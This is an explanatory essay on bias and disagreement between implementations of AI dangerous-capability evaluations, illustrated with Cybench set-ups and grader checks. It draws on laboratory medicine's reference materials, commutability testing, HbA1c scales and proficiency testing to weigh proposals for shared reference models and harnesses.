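# Reference materials and disagreement between implementations in AI capability evaluations

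## What a capability evaluation measures and how it can be biased

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests, usually before release, and government institutes and independent firms run their own. The result is normally a score, such as the share of tasks the model solved or a grade for a plan it wrote.

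The score depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. A language model takes in text and produces text, so to carry out a task of many steps it needs software that gives it instructions, executes its commands, keeps a record and stops it when a budget runs out. Evaluators call everything around the model the harness. Two evaluators who put the same model in different harnesses can get different scores, and for most dangerous capabilities nobody has an independent true value to show which score is closer. Medical laboratories have long had a related problem, since two instruments can give different readings for the same blood sample. They manage it partly with reference materials, which are stable, well-characterised samples that many laboratories measure in common. Do AI evaluations have biases that differ between evaluators and change with the level of capability?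 If so, could shared reference models or a shared reference harness correct them?

### One cyber task, from prompt to score

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string, the flag. In one task, MOTP, the target is a web login that requires one-time passwords. The model receives a short prompt with the server's address and a list of files. The files are a copy of the site's source code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. One file exposes the administrator's name and password, and another contains a faulty comparison that lets an attacker skip the one-time passwords. A model that notices both can log in to the live server and read the real flag.

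The harness runs the model in a loop. At each step the model receives the original prompt and its last three responses with their results, then writes some reasoning and issues a command. The harness executes the command on a Linux machine and returns the output. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or has used 15 steps. A small program then compares the answer with the flag and records 1 or 0.

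Another competent evaluator could have done almost every part of this differently, including the choice of tasks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used a later edition of Cybench with 39 tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes ten tasks from a similar collection, InterCode CTF, because they contain errors. Keeping a task that an error has made impossible lowers every model's score. The prompt can vary too. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, lets the user choose which tasks to load and which variant of each, and the "easy" and "hard" variants differ in how much the prompt reveals. Zhang and colleagues also ran their tasks in a guided form, in which a series of questions, such as which file contains the account credentials, leads up to the flag. Even a single sentence in the prompt can matter.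 Zhang and colleagues told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge, because models had refused to take part in early experiments with prompts.

Their standard agent could issue only shell commands. When they gave two models a fuller terminal or web search instead, one model did better and the other did worse. The budget can be set in steps, dollars, or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Capture the Flags* (2026) allows 200,000 tokens per run on Cybench tasks, and Kassianik and colleagues stopped most models after $2.10 of usage.

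"Number of attempts" can mean either the number of answers a model may submit within one run or the number of separate runs an evaluator gives it. Evaluators also differ in how they combine the runs. If a model solves a task in 30% of runs, its expected average over three runs is 30%, but an evaluator who counts the task as solved if any of the three succeeds will credit the model 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Both figures correctly describe the same behaviour. Programmers can also confuse one kind of limit with another. Until a correction in May 2026, the code for Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, another cyber test, treated each task's limit on turns as a limit on submitted answers.

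The last step is to find the answer in the model's output and mark it. Zhang and colleagues gave credit when the model submitted the flag and also when the flag only appeared in the output of a command. Kassianik and colleagues accepted any submission that contained the flag, regardless of capitalisation. Multiple-choice tests need code that picks out the chosen letter, and this code can miss a right answer in an unexpected format. Where no program can recognise a right answer, evaluators often use a second language model as the grader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, warns that the choice of grader can affect the score considerably. Epoch AI also found that the company serving the model affects the results. Some providers of open models cut responses short, and the evaluator may mistake this for a weakness of the model.

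Two set-ups of Cybench, side by side, share little beyond the tasks:

| | Zhang and colleagues, first experiment | Kassianik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | 39 |
| Tools | Shell commands | Shell commands and Python |
| Memory | Prompt and last three steps | Whole run, compressed when the model's context is 90% full |
| Budget per run | 15 steps | $2.10 of usage for most models |
| Answers allowed per run | 1 | 3 |
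| Runs per task | 1 | 3, averaged |

An implementation is the combination of harness, settings, task set and scoring that one evaluator uses to run an evaluation. Each column of the table is an implementation of "Cybench". A headline that gives only the benchmark's name and a percentage leaves out the implementation.

### Two senses of "no ground truth"

Ground truth is an independent true value that an evaluator can check a result against. People who complain that AI evaluations lack ground truth may mean either of two things.

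The first is an item without an answer key. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can guide a person through laboratory work. In one example, the model must write a plan for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Many different plans could work, so experts wrote a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and a language model grades each plan against it. A plan that reaches 5 counts as feasible. When human experts regraded a small subset of the plans that the automatic grader had called feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the rubric required the plan to name a specific DNA vector, and the automatic grader accepted generic ones. The experts used the same rubric, so the disagreement was about how strictly to read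 it. The regrading did not test whether the plans would work in a greenhouse, and the rubric can be wrong about that too, because a valid method that its writers did not think of gets a low score.

The second sense concerns the model as a whole. Nobody has an independent value for how much a given model could contribute to a real attack, and a perfect answer key does not supply one. In an extreme case, Kassianik and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, which has a known flag for every task. The answer key was correct, but the model scored 0% because it refused all 117 runs before using a single tool. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the zero to the model's safeguards and do not take it as a lack of ability. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on a set of defensive tasks, which involved investigating break-ins from log files.

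Even without refusals, a model that captured every flag would only have shown that it can solve contest puzzles. Whether that skill leads to harm depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A novice and a well-equipped state will face such constraints at different points on that path. In biology, the gap between success on a written task and success in the laboratory can be wide. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a trial it cites with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the work in several stages.

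Trials of this kind, in which some participants have the model and others do not, are the closest thing to an independent check. Pencharz and colleagues call them the gold standard for measuring helpfulness, but also slow and expensive. They still do not give a true value for the risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to find alone. Somebody could in principle supply the missing answer key by following the petunia protocol and observing the result, but nobody would be willing to complete the equivalent experiment for the capability to cause harm.

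### Bias, random error and a simple model of both

In measurement science, the measurand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. A result can be biased only relative to a measurand, so an evaluator has to choose one first. A result of 0% for Claude Fable 5 on offensive tasks may be about right if the measurand is what an ordinary customer could get out of the model, but it is very probably far too low if the measurand is what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, therefore recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they run an evaluation.

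Once the measurand is fixed, a score can still be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error changes from one repetition to the next. Models generate text partly at random, and NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove the randomness. Bias is systematic error, which stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the procedure. A difference between two scores is not in itself evidence of bias. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with one model on a science test of 198 questions and got averages from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much.

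A simple equation holds both kinds of error:

y = a + bx + e

Here x is the true level, y is the evaluator's reading and e is random error, which averages to zero. The constant bias a shifts every reading by the same number of points, and the proportional bias b stretches or shrinks the scale. An unbiased evaluator has a = 0 and b = 1. *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing* (Aoki, Leão and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to eight laboratories that measured the power of the same engine at several speeds. In proficiency testing, many laboratories measure one sample and an organiser compares their results with an assigned value.

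In an invented example, evaluator A adds 5 points to every score (a = 5, b = 1), while evaluator B uses a harness in which models show only four-fifths of what they can do (a = 0, b = 0.8). For two models with true levels of 10 and 90, A reports 15 and 95, and B reports 8 and 72. A is 5 points too high in both cases. B is 2 points too low for the weak model and 18 too low for the strong one, so its bias is range-dependent, meaning that the size of the error changes with the true level. If someone checked B only on the weak model and added 2 points to correct it, B would still be 16 points too low for the strong one. The straight line is a simplification, since A would report a true level of 98% as 103%, which no test can return, so the relationship between true and measured levels must curve near the ends of a percentage scale.

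Leaving random error aside, B's reading is always 0.8 times A's, minus 4. Anyone with enough shared models could work that out from the readings alone and convert one evaluator's scores into the other's, but they could not tell which evaluator was right. The same readings would arise if A were perfect and B had both kinds of bias, or the other way round. Because the equation cannot settle which laboratory to trust, Aoki and colleagues choose one as the reference and set its a to 0 and its b to 1.

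Averaging more runs does not remove the bias either. The average of n runs is a + bx plus the average of the random errors. The typical size of that average error shrinks with the square root of n, while a and b stay the same. Suppose B's single runs scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 10 points. One run of the strong model, if it lands on the mean, gives 72 with a 95% interval from about 52 to 92, which contains the true level of 90. A hundred runs narrow the interval to between 70 and 74, well below the true level. Similarly, Pencharz and colleagues had the petunia grader grade every plan ten times and took the median, which reduced the variation in its grades but not its leniency.

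### Why thresholds make bias matter

Some bias is tolerable when the goal is to rank models. If an evaluator tests two models with the same implementation, and the same a and b apply to both, the constant bias cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Proportional bias changes the size of the gap (B reports the 80-point gap between the two models as 64) but not the ranking.

Developers' safety frameworks depend on the value of a score, not only on how it ranks models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published documents that name in advance capabilities that would create intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some frameworks require specified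 safeguards for a model that reaches such a threshold, while others require the company to assess the remaining risk before deploying it. The Forum observes that even a large measurement error makes no difference when a model is far below a threshold, but that inferences from test scores become less reliable as the model gets close. If a company in the invented example had set its threshold at 80, the strong model would need safeguards according to A's score but not B's.

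There are three main views about what to do. The first is that evaluators should calibrate against shared references, either by all testing the same reference models or by comparing their harnesses with an agreed one, and correct their readings accordingly. This requires references that behave across harnesses as ordinary models do, a property laboratory scientists call commutability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) represents the second view, that evaluators should fit the harness to the claim under test and report it in full, since a harness suited to comparing models may understate what any one of them can do. The third is that the capability must first be defined, including the actor and the harmful outcome, because until then there is no true value for a reading to differ from.

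## How laboratory medicine makes different instruments agree

Hospital instruments give different results for the same blood sample partly because their manufacturers use different chemistry. A doctor who compares a patient's result with last year's, or with a threshold from a clinical trial, needs both numbers to be on the same scale. Laboratory medicine developed methods for this problem, and the proposal for shared AI references borrows them. They are simplest to apply when the substance is a single molecule that a chemist can purify and weigh. But Theodorsson (2023), in *Reference materials and reference measuring systems*, estimates that probably more than half of the biomarkers that medical laboratories measure are complex and variable mixtures, and for many of those the field has had to use substitutes for a true value.

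### From a definition to a patient's result

A measurement result is called traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. ISO 17511, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how manufacturers of medical tests should build such chains.

The chain begins with a definition of the measurand, such as the amount of glucose per litre of blood plasma. A national metrology institute takes pure glucose, checks its identity and purity, and dissolves a known amount in a known volume of water. It uses the solution to calibrate a reference measurement procedure, a thoroughly studied method whose results depend little on what else the sample contains. The institute uses that procedure to measure a large batch of human serum, which it issues as a certified reference material with a certificate stating the value, its uncertainty and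 its traceability. An instrument manufacturer uses this material to calibrate its own procedure, which it then uses to assign values to the calibrators it sells with its instruments. A hospital laboratory runs these calibrators on its instrument, which uses the results to convert the signal from a patient's sample into a concentration.

Each link in the chain adds uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference procedure contributes 0.5%, the reference material 1%, the manufacturer's calibrator 1.5% and the hospital's own measurement 3%. If these errors are independent, their squares add, and the patient's result has an uncertainty of √(0.5² + 1² + 1.5² + 3²), or about 3.5%, most of it from the hospital's measurement. An undetected bias near the top of the chain passes to every instrument below, so comparing those instruments with one another would not reveal it.

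For many substances, some of the chain's upper links do not exist. The chain may then start from a material whose value an international body has fixed by agreement, or from an agreed protocol for bringing procedures into line. If neither exists, it starts from the manufacturer's own calibrator, with an arbitrary value. According to Theodorsson, when no commutable certified material or agreed international calibrator is available, a manufacturer may use an alternative, such as a panel of human samples or samples with the substance added. The manufacturer must document why it chose the alternative, assign it a value with an uncertainty, and show that it behaves like patients' samples at each step where it is used.

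ISO has separate standards for the parts of this system:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 17511 | Traceability of the values of calibrators and human samples |
| ISO 15193 | Reference measurement procedures |
| ISO 15194 | Certified reference materials and their documentation |
| ISO 15195 | Competence of laboratories that run reference procedures |
| ISO 21151 | International harmonisation protocols |
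| ISO 17034 | Competence of reference material producers |
| ISO 33403 | Use of reference materials |
| ISO/IEC 17043 and ISO 13528 | Proficiency testing and its statistics |

### Commutability and how to test it

Routine instruments measure patients' samples without purifying them first, so proteins, fats and other contents of the sample can affect the reading. A reference material is useful for calibrating these instruments only if its contents affect the reading in the same way as those of a patient's sample. Producers make reference materials by pooling blood from several donors, adding preservatives, and freezing or freeze-drying the result. Freeze-drying removes the water that holds large protein molecules in shape, and they may not regain that shape when a laboratory dissolves the material again. This change may affect the readings of some instruments but not others.

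Suppose instrument A reads patients' samples correctly and instrument B reads them 20% too low. A commutable reference material with a certified value of 100 reads 100 on A and 80 on B. B's manufacturer multiplies all of B's readings by 100/80, or 1.25, which corrects the patients' results. But if processing has altered the material so that B reads it as 100, B appears to need no correction, and its patients' results stay 20% too low. If B reads the altered material as 60 instead, the correction factor becomes 1.67, and a patient whose true level is 100 gets a result of 133, which is 33% too high instead of 20% too low.

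A working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) has published tests for commutability. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3* (Budd, Weykamp and colleagues, 2017) describes the test for materials intended as calibrators. The test is to recalibrate every procedure with the candidate material and check whether the procedures then agree on patients' samples.

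Budd and colleagues give an example with 40 patient samples and seven measuring procedures. For each sample, they discarded the highest and lowest of the seven results and took the mean of the other five as the target. A procedure's bias was its median percentage difference from the target over the 40 samples. They used medians so that a few odd samples would not distort the estimate. Their criterion was that the highest and lowest biases should differ by no more than 6%. An assessor should set this limit beforehand, based on medical needs. They then recalibrated all seven procedures with the candidate material, at two concentrations, and calculated the biases again.

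| Procedure | Median bias before | Median bias after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| 2 | 9.5% | −0.3% |
| 3 | 20.7% | −0.2% |
| 4 | 46.6% | −0.3% |
| 5 | −30.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 | −19.4% | −21.3% |
| 7 | −11.4% | −1.1% |
| Range, all seven | 76.6% | 21.6% |
| Range without procedure 6 | 76.6% | 1.5% |

The material failed for the group of seven but passed for the other six once Budd and colleagues had excluded procedure 6. They explain the difference by treating a procedure's reading, apart from random error, as x × g × h, where x is the true concentration, g is the error in the values of its calibrators, and h is the error that arises because the reference material behaves unlike patients' samples. Recalibration sets g to 1 but doesn't change h, which was about 0.79 for procedure 6. An assessor also has to rule out a badly fitting calibration curve before attributing the error to the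 material. The bias of procedure 6 was steady across the whole range, which pointed to the material. A manufacturer that calibrated procedure 6 with this material could truthfully claim traceability while reporting patients' levels about a fifth too low.

Procedures 4 and 7 had biases that changed with concentration. For procedure 4, the percentage error grew steadily towards low concentrations, which suggested a constant offset on top of a proportional one. Two concentrations of the reference material were enough to correct both, whereas a single concentration could have corrected only the proportional part. The bias of procedure 7 shifted only at the highest concentrations, and a straight-line correction left that shift in place. Budd and colleagues say that the median of −1.1% does not describe this procedure accurately, and they leave it to the manufacturer to improve the design.

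Even where recalibration brought the procedures' averages into agreement, individual samples still scattered around each procedure's typical bias, with a robust estimate of the standard deviation between about 3.5% and 5%. Two procedures that agree almost perfectly on average can therefore still give noticeably different results for the same patient.

A manufacturer may keep a non-commutable material in the chain if it works out a correction factor, usually by running a panel of patients' samples, and adds that factor's uncertainty to the total. In *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020) prefer to find the cause of a bias and remove it, because corrections bring in further assumptions. They also object to the usual definitions of commutability,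 which treat it as a property of the material, and argue that it belongs to the material and a particular procedure together. A material that has passed with six procedures may fail with a seventh introduced later, so someone has to test it again with each new procedure.

### HbA1c: two scales and a line between them

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at a particular site, and the share of haemoglobin in this form reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Doctors measure this share to diagnose diabetes and follow treatment.

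Two scales are in use. The older one comes from an American programme, the NGSP, which aligned laboratories with the method used in a large trial of diabetes treatment. That method also picked up some molecules other than HbA1c. The IFCC later defined the measurand by its exact molecular structure and built a reference procedure that detects only that. The two organisations' laboratories measured the same blood samples and published an equation that links the scales:

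NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

An IFCC result of 48 mmol/mol converts to 4.39 + 2.15, or about 6.5% on the NGSP scale, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. A result of 53 mmol/mol converts to 7.0%, a common treatment target.

The slope looks small because the units differ. With both scales in percent (10 mmol/mol is 1%), the NGSP value follows the a + bx model of bias, with a = 2.15 and a slope b of 0.915. A sample at 3.0% on the IFCC scale is at 4.9% on the NGSP scale, a gap of 1.9 points. At 10.0% on the IFCC scale, the NGSP value is 11.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. Subtracting a fixed amount from NGSP results would therefore convert them correctly at only one level.

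The IFCC scale is arguably the better measure of the molecule, but the evidence linking results to eye and kidney damage came from patients whose results were on the older scale. The equation lets doctors use that evidence with results on either scale. Badrick, Beasley-Green and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Result harmonization in medical laboratories* that a decision threshold from a clinical study is useful elsewhere only if laboratories' results are unbiased or their bias is known and managed. The work on glycated haemoglobin was slow, taking 20 years by Theodorsson's estimate.

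### Values fixed by agreement or by procedure

The calibration chain for HbA1c starts with a specific molecule. Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which doctors measure to check the thyroid gland, exists in the body as a mixture of molecular variants, so nobody can prepare and weigh a single pure substance to serve as the reference. Instead, the World Health Organization (WHO) supplies an International Standard, which consists of ampoules of hormone extracted from pooled human pituitary glands and purified. For the first batch of such a material, WHO declares that a certain amount contains a certain number of international units. This number is arbitrary, so it carries no uncertainty from calibration. Laboratories then measure each later batch against the one before it.

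Such a unit cannot be wrong, but a laboratory can still measure wrongly in it. According to Theodorsson, the material is fit for calibration only if its producers have clearly defined the quantity in relation to its medical use and have checked commutability with a representative set of procedures. In some schemes, a group of suitable procedures is used to measure the material, and the organisers assign it the mean of the results after removing outliers. Beauchamp and colleagues distinguish standardisation, which changes procedures so that they give true values, from harmonisation, which brings them into agreement even when nobody knows the true value. WHO units support harmonisation.

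Physical science has similar cases. Chemists express small differences in the isotopes of water on a scale defined by two reference waters, one representing the ocean and the other, from Antarctica, low in heavy hydrogen. An international convention gives both waters exact values. Similarly, the kilogram was defined from 1889 to 2019 as the mass of one metal cylinder. ISO's *Reference materials* (2024), the standard on using them, lists setting up conventional scales as an accepted purpose.

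In other cases the procedure defines the quantity. A Rockwell hardness test presses a diamond tip into a metal surface under specified forces and measures the depth of the dent. Rockwell hardness is defined as the result of this test, so metal has no underlying value that a better method could reveal. NIST sells steel test blocks for checking hardness machines. It certifies each block with a specially built machine that applies force with dead weights and measures depth by laser, and it verifies the shape of the diamond separately. A customer whose machine gives a different reading on the block knows that the machine departs from the definition.

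Beauchamp and colleagues accept a quantity of this kind only if a procedure defines it uniquely, if a document, normally from a standards organisation or government agency, describes the procedure well, and if the people who make the measurements know, accept and use it. The true value is then whatever the procedure gives. Results are still uncertain because repetitions vary, instruments need corrections, and the blocks are not perfectly uniform or stable. Only results from the same procedure are comparable. A laboratory that measures hardness in another way is measuring a different quantity, not making an error. The definition also does not show whether the result is useful, for example for predicting how fast a part will wear, so engineers have to establish that separately.

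### Proficiency testing

Laboratories use calibration to set their instruments and proficiency testing, which medical laboratories also call external quality assessment, to check how well they are performing. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends laboratories portions of the same sample without disclosing its value. The organiser then compares their results with an assigned value, which is either a reference laboratory's measurement or a consensus calculated from the participants' own results.

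A common way to score a result is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and s is a standard deviation that the organiser has set for the round. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. The rating therefore depends on how much deviation the organiser will tolerate as well as on the laboratory. If X is 50 and s is 2, a laboratory that reports 55 has a z of 2.5 and gets a warning, but if s is 1, the same result has a z of 5 and requires action.

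It also depends on where X comes from. If most participants use an instrument that reads 10% too high, the consensus will be close to 10% too high, and the few accurate laboratories will look inaccurate. Taking the value from a reference laboratory avoids this, provided that the laboratory's own procedure is sound. If the sample is non-commutable, agreement or disagreement between two instruments may not hold for patient samples. Badrick and colleagues therefore hold that a round can check traceability only if the sample is commutable and its value comes from a reference procedure or a commutable certified material. Such rounds are expensive, and they would rather have one good round a year than many poor ones.

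For complex biomarkers, even a commutable sample may not be enough, because it contains only one of the many mixtures that occur in patients. Theodorsson estimates that a proper comparison would take about 80 samples, each measured three times, and calls those 240 measurements unrealistic for routine testing. Organisers often settle for comparing laboratories that use the same type of instrument. Laboratories can also track the median result of their patients from day to day, assuming that differences between individuals average out. This can show that instruments have drifted apart, but not which one is closest to the reference.

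A z-score at one level can miss a bias that changes along the range. Suppose a laboratory has a constant bias of 6 and a proportional bias of 0.8, so it reports 14, 30 and 46 for true levels of 10, 30 and 50. It gets a perfect score on the middle sample, and its average error over all three is zero. To detect such biases, Aoki and colleagues, whose engine study compared eight laboratories at several speeds, devised a joint test of whether a laboratory's constant bias is 0 and its proportional bias is 1, relative to the reference laboratory. They first test all the laboratories together and, if they find a difference, test each one separately, adjusting for the number of tests.

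The method gives too many false alarms when there are too few repetitions. Aoki and colleagues simulated five laboratories that had no bias and measured at five levels, and they set the test to give a false alarm in 5% of cases. With three repetitions per level and the noisiest measurements they tried, the false alarm rate was 12.6%. Thirty repetitions brought it down to 5.6%.

### Finding a changing error by dilution

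Proficiency testing requires someone to supply an assigned value. A parallelism test can detect some kinds of range-dependent error without one, because it relies on known ratios. A laboratory dilutes a patient's sample to half strength, then a quarter and so on, measures each dilution, and multiplies each reading by the dilution factor. If the assay (the chemical test) works consistently, the results agree. They are usually plotted as a curve, which should run parallel to the curve for the assay's calibration standard.

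Parallelism testing can reveal a constant offset or a nonlinear response, but not a purely proportional error. In the model from the previous section, an assay reads a + b(x/d) when a sample with true level x is diluted by a factor of d. Multiplying by d to correct for the dilution gives ad + bx, which changes with d unless the constant bias a is zero. For example, with a true level of 80, an assay that always reads 5 too high gives corrected results of 85, 90 and 100 at full, half and quarter strength. An assay that reads everything at four-fifths of its true level gives 64 each time, so the test does not detect the error.

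Petzold, Pum and Crabb (2025), in *Parallelism in Neurodegenerative Biomarker Tests*, reviewed how well assays for proteins linked to brain disease meet this requirement. In one typical failure they describe, the corrected concentration rises with dilution, which can happen when clumps of protein break up and release molecules the assay had missed. In another, it falls as the diluted sample approaches the lowest level the assay can detect. Many assays are parallel over only part of the range. The clumping example also shows a weakness of the method, since diluting a sample may change more than its concentration.

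Regulators require the test on real patients' samples. Laboratories sometimes add a purified protein to a sample and dilute that instead. This is easier but doesn't test the same thing, since the added protein may differ from the natural one and does not reproduce its clumping. Petzold and colleagues found 44 eligible studies, of which only 19 reported enough data to draw the curves. From those they drew 49 plots and judged by eye whether any stretch was parallel. Seven plots (14%) passed, typically over about three successive doublings of the dilution. Others might judge individual plots differently, but requiring only a parallel stretch is a lenient standard, and most assays did not meet it. For those assays, the reported concentration may depend on how far the laboratory diluted the sample.

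### Where standardisation has failed

Badrick and colleagues, reporting on a 2025 workshop of the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine, acknowledge that several standardisation efforts left large biases between procedures. Some failed because nobody had defined the measurand clearly. In others, the procedures differed in selectivity, meaning that they responded to different molecules, so recalibration could not make them agree. Non-commutable reference materials are a frequent cause of failure. Manufacturers have also prepared calibrators inconsistently from the same reference material, or have not adopted it at all.

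A claim of traceability is weak evidence of agreement. If two reference systems exist for one substance and nobody has compared them, two manufacturers can each follow a legitimate traceability chain and their instruments can still give different results. The Joint Committee now asks producers of a new reference to show how closely it agrees with the existing one.

A working group examined international proficiency test results for six common tumour markers, which doctors use in caring for cancer patients, and found that results for four of them did not agree sufficiently between assays. In a study at one laboratory, recalibrating the assays with a correction calculated from patients' samples reduced the average difference between them for all four markers. Relevant differences remained in individual samples, as in the example of Budd and colleagues.

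For thyroid tests, implementation has lagged years behind the science. Researchers published a proof of concept for the reference systems for thyroid-stimulating hormone and for free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in 2016 and 2017. Agreement between assays has improved, but the systems had not been formally implemented by early 2026. Badrick and colleagues attribute the delay partly to manufacturers' finances and differing national regulations. Doctors have shown little demand for the change, volunteers coordinate the work, and legislation calls for traceability, but few mechanisms exist to enforce it.

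## The case for shared reference harnesses and reference models

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the calibration chains in laboratory medicine, and several groups of researchers and government scientists argue that it needs its own measurement science. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) compares the field with biology in the 17th century, when the scientists who used microscopes also built them. Specialists later took over making the instruments, but in AI the community that builds models still builds the tests. Academics gain from tests that attract citations and companies from tests that make their latest product look good, so neither has much reason to do the slower work of building careful tests. Saxon and colleagues call for a separate profession of "model metrology", whose members would develop tests, share techniques and criticise one another's work.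 Machine translation already works partly this way. Since 2006, the Conference on Machine Translation has run shared tasks that test both translation systems and the metrics researchers use to score them.

Government scientists make a similar case. Keller, Steed and Bergman are researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, they write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their open questions include how to combine results from different evaluations and what to do when benchmarks conflict. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, Duncan argues that bodies such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory are well placed to help because they do not compete with the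 companies whose products they measure, specialise in tracing results back to a primary standard, and belong to an international network that keeps countries' measurements comparable.

More accurate measurement would also reduce unnecessary restrictions on models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current risk measurements generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that better ones should reduce the need for large safety margins. Suppose readings can be up to 15 points too low, and a company wants safeguards on every model with a true level of 80 or more. It has to apply them to every model with a reading of 65 or more, including some whose true level is well below 80. If calibration cut the possible error to 5 points, the company could raise that cutoff to 75.

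Evaluators could get some of this benefit without knowing a model's true capability. A shared AI reference might put their results on one scale, as WHO's units do for thyroid-stimulating hormone. One evaluator could then use a threshold that another had worked out in its own harness. This is hard at present. According to *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for dangerous-capability tests, earlier tests cover a single capability, belong to a single company, or produce separate measurements that nobody can combine into one profile. Proposals for governing AI nevertheless assume that comparable third-party measurements exist.

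Some advocates would go further and have outside bodies run every developer's model in the same set-up before release. A company that believed its own harness showed the model's abilities better could ask for a second set of results using that harness, and the outside body would publish both. The outside body could still revise its method, as long as it marked results from different versions of the method as not comparable.

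These arguments support shared measurement in general more strongly than they support any particular reference. Saxon and colleagues want tests fitted to specific uses, which would probably increase the number of implementations, and they do not propose reference models. The CAISI researchers list questions without naming a reference model or harness as the answer. No evaluator appears to have completed a calibration round with reference models for dangerous capabilities. The case therefore rests on the analogy with other fields, a few partial precedents, and reasoning about how such references would work.

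### Three things evaluators could share

Evaluators could each run the same reference model, an AI model with frozen weights and settings, in their own harness. Any difference in scores beyond random error would then come from the implementations, but the comparison would not show which part of an implementation caused it.

The nearest precedent is *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how often AI systems give unsafe responses. MLCommons grades each system against a reference system made up of the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and it uses the worse of their two scores as the reference score. The automatic evaluator probably labels too many responses as unsafe, but it makes the same kind of mistake with the reference models, so much of the error cancels out in the comparison.

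Dividing a system's result by the reference's removes some evaluator errors but not others. Suppose a system's true rate of unsafe responses is 2% and the reference's is 1%, a ratio of 2. If an evaluator reports one and a half times the true rate, it gets 3% and 1.5%, and the ratio is still 2. If it instead adds one percentage point to each rate, it gets 3% and 2%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. MLCommons expects its reference system to improve over time, which raises the standard for other systems. That suits a benchmark meant to encourage safer products, but a reference used for calibration has to stay the same.

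A reference harness gives every model the same tools, budget and scoring, so all the scores are on one scale. An evaluator who prefers another harness can run the same models in both and see how the results differ. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines bias for a related case, in which an evaluator has to decide whether an updated agent is better than another version. The evaluator measures the improvement with its everyday method and again with a reference procedure fixed in advance. The evaluator's bias is the average difference between the two measurements. If the everyday method gives an improvement of 12 points on average and the reference procedure gives 7, the bias is 5 points. An error that shifts both versions' scores equally cancels out in the comparison, so this definition covers only errors that affect the two versions differently.

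Evaluators cannot detect a reference harness's faults by comparing results they all obtained with it. If its budget is too small for strong models, they will all underestimate those models and still agree closely with one another. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warn in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that their own work on Inspect Evals carries this risk, because an error in a widely adopted implementation can spread through the whole field.

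Evaluators could also share a fixed set of transcripts, records of what models did in earlier runs, and score them with their own graders. Nobody would have to run the tested models again, and any disagreement would come from the graders. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, includes a small check of this kind on one grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers drew 360 transcripts at random, 120 from each of three harnesses, and compared the grader's labels with those of programs that checked the recorded outcomes. The labels agreed for 92.5% of transcripts on whether the agent had completed its task, and for 89.7% on whether an attack had succeeded. For two other properties, human annotators labelled 300 transcripts without seeing the grader's answers, and agreement was about 85%.

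An agreement rate does not show how large the grader's bias is. On task completion, the grader's verdicts differed from the programs' on about 27 of the 360 transcripts. If all 27 were failures marked as successes, the success rate it reported would be 7.5 percentage points too high. If about half were successes marked as failures, the errors would nearly cancel.

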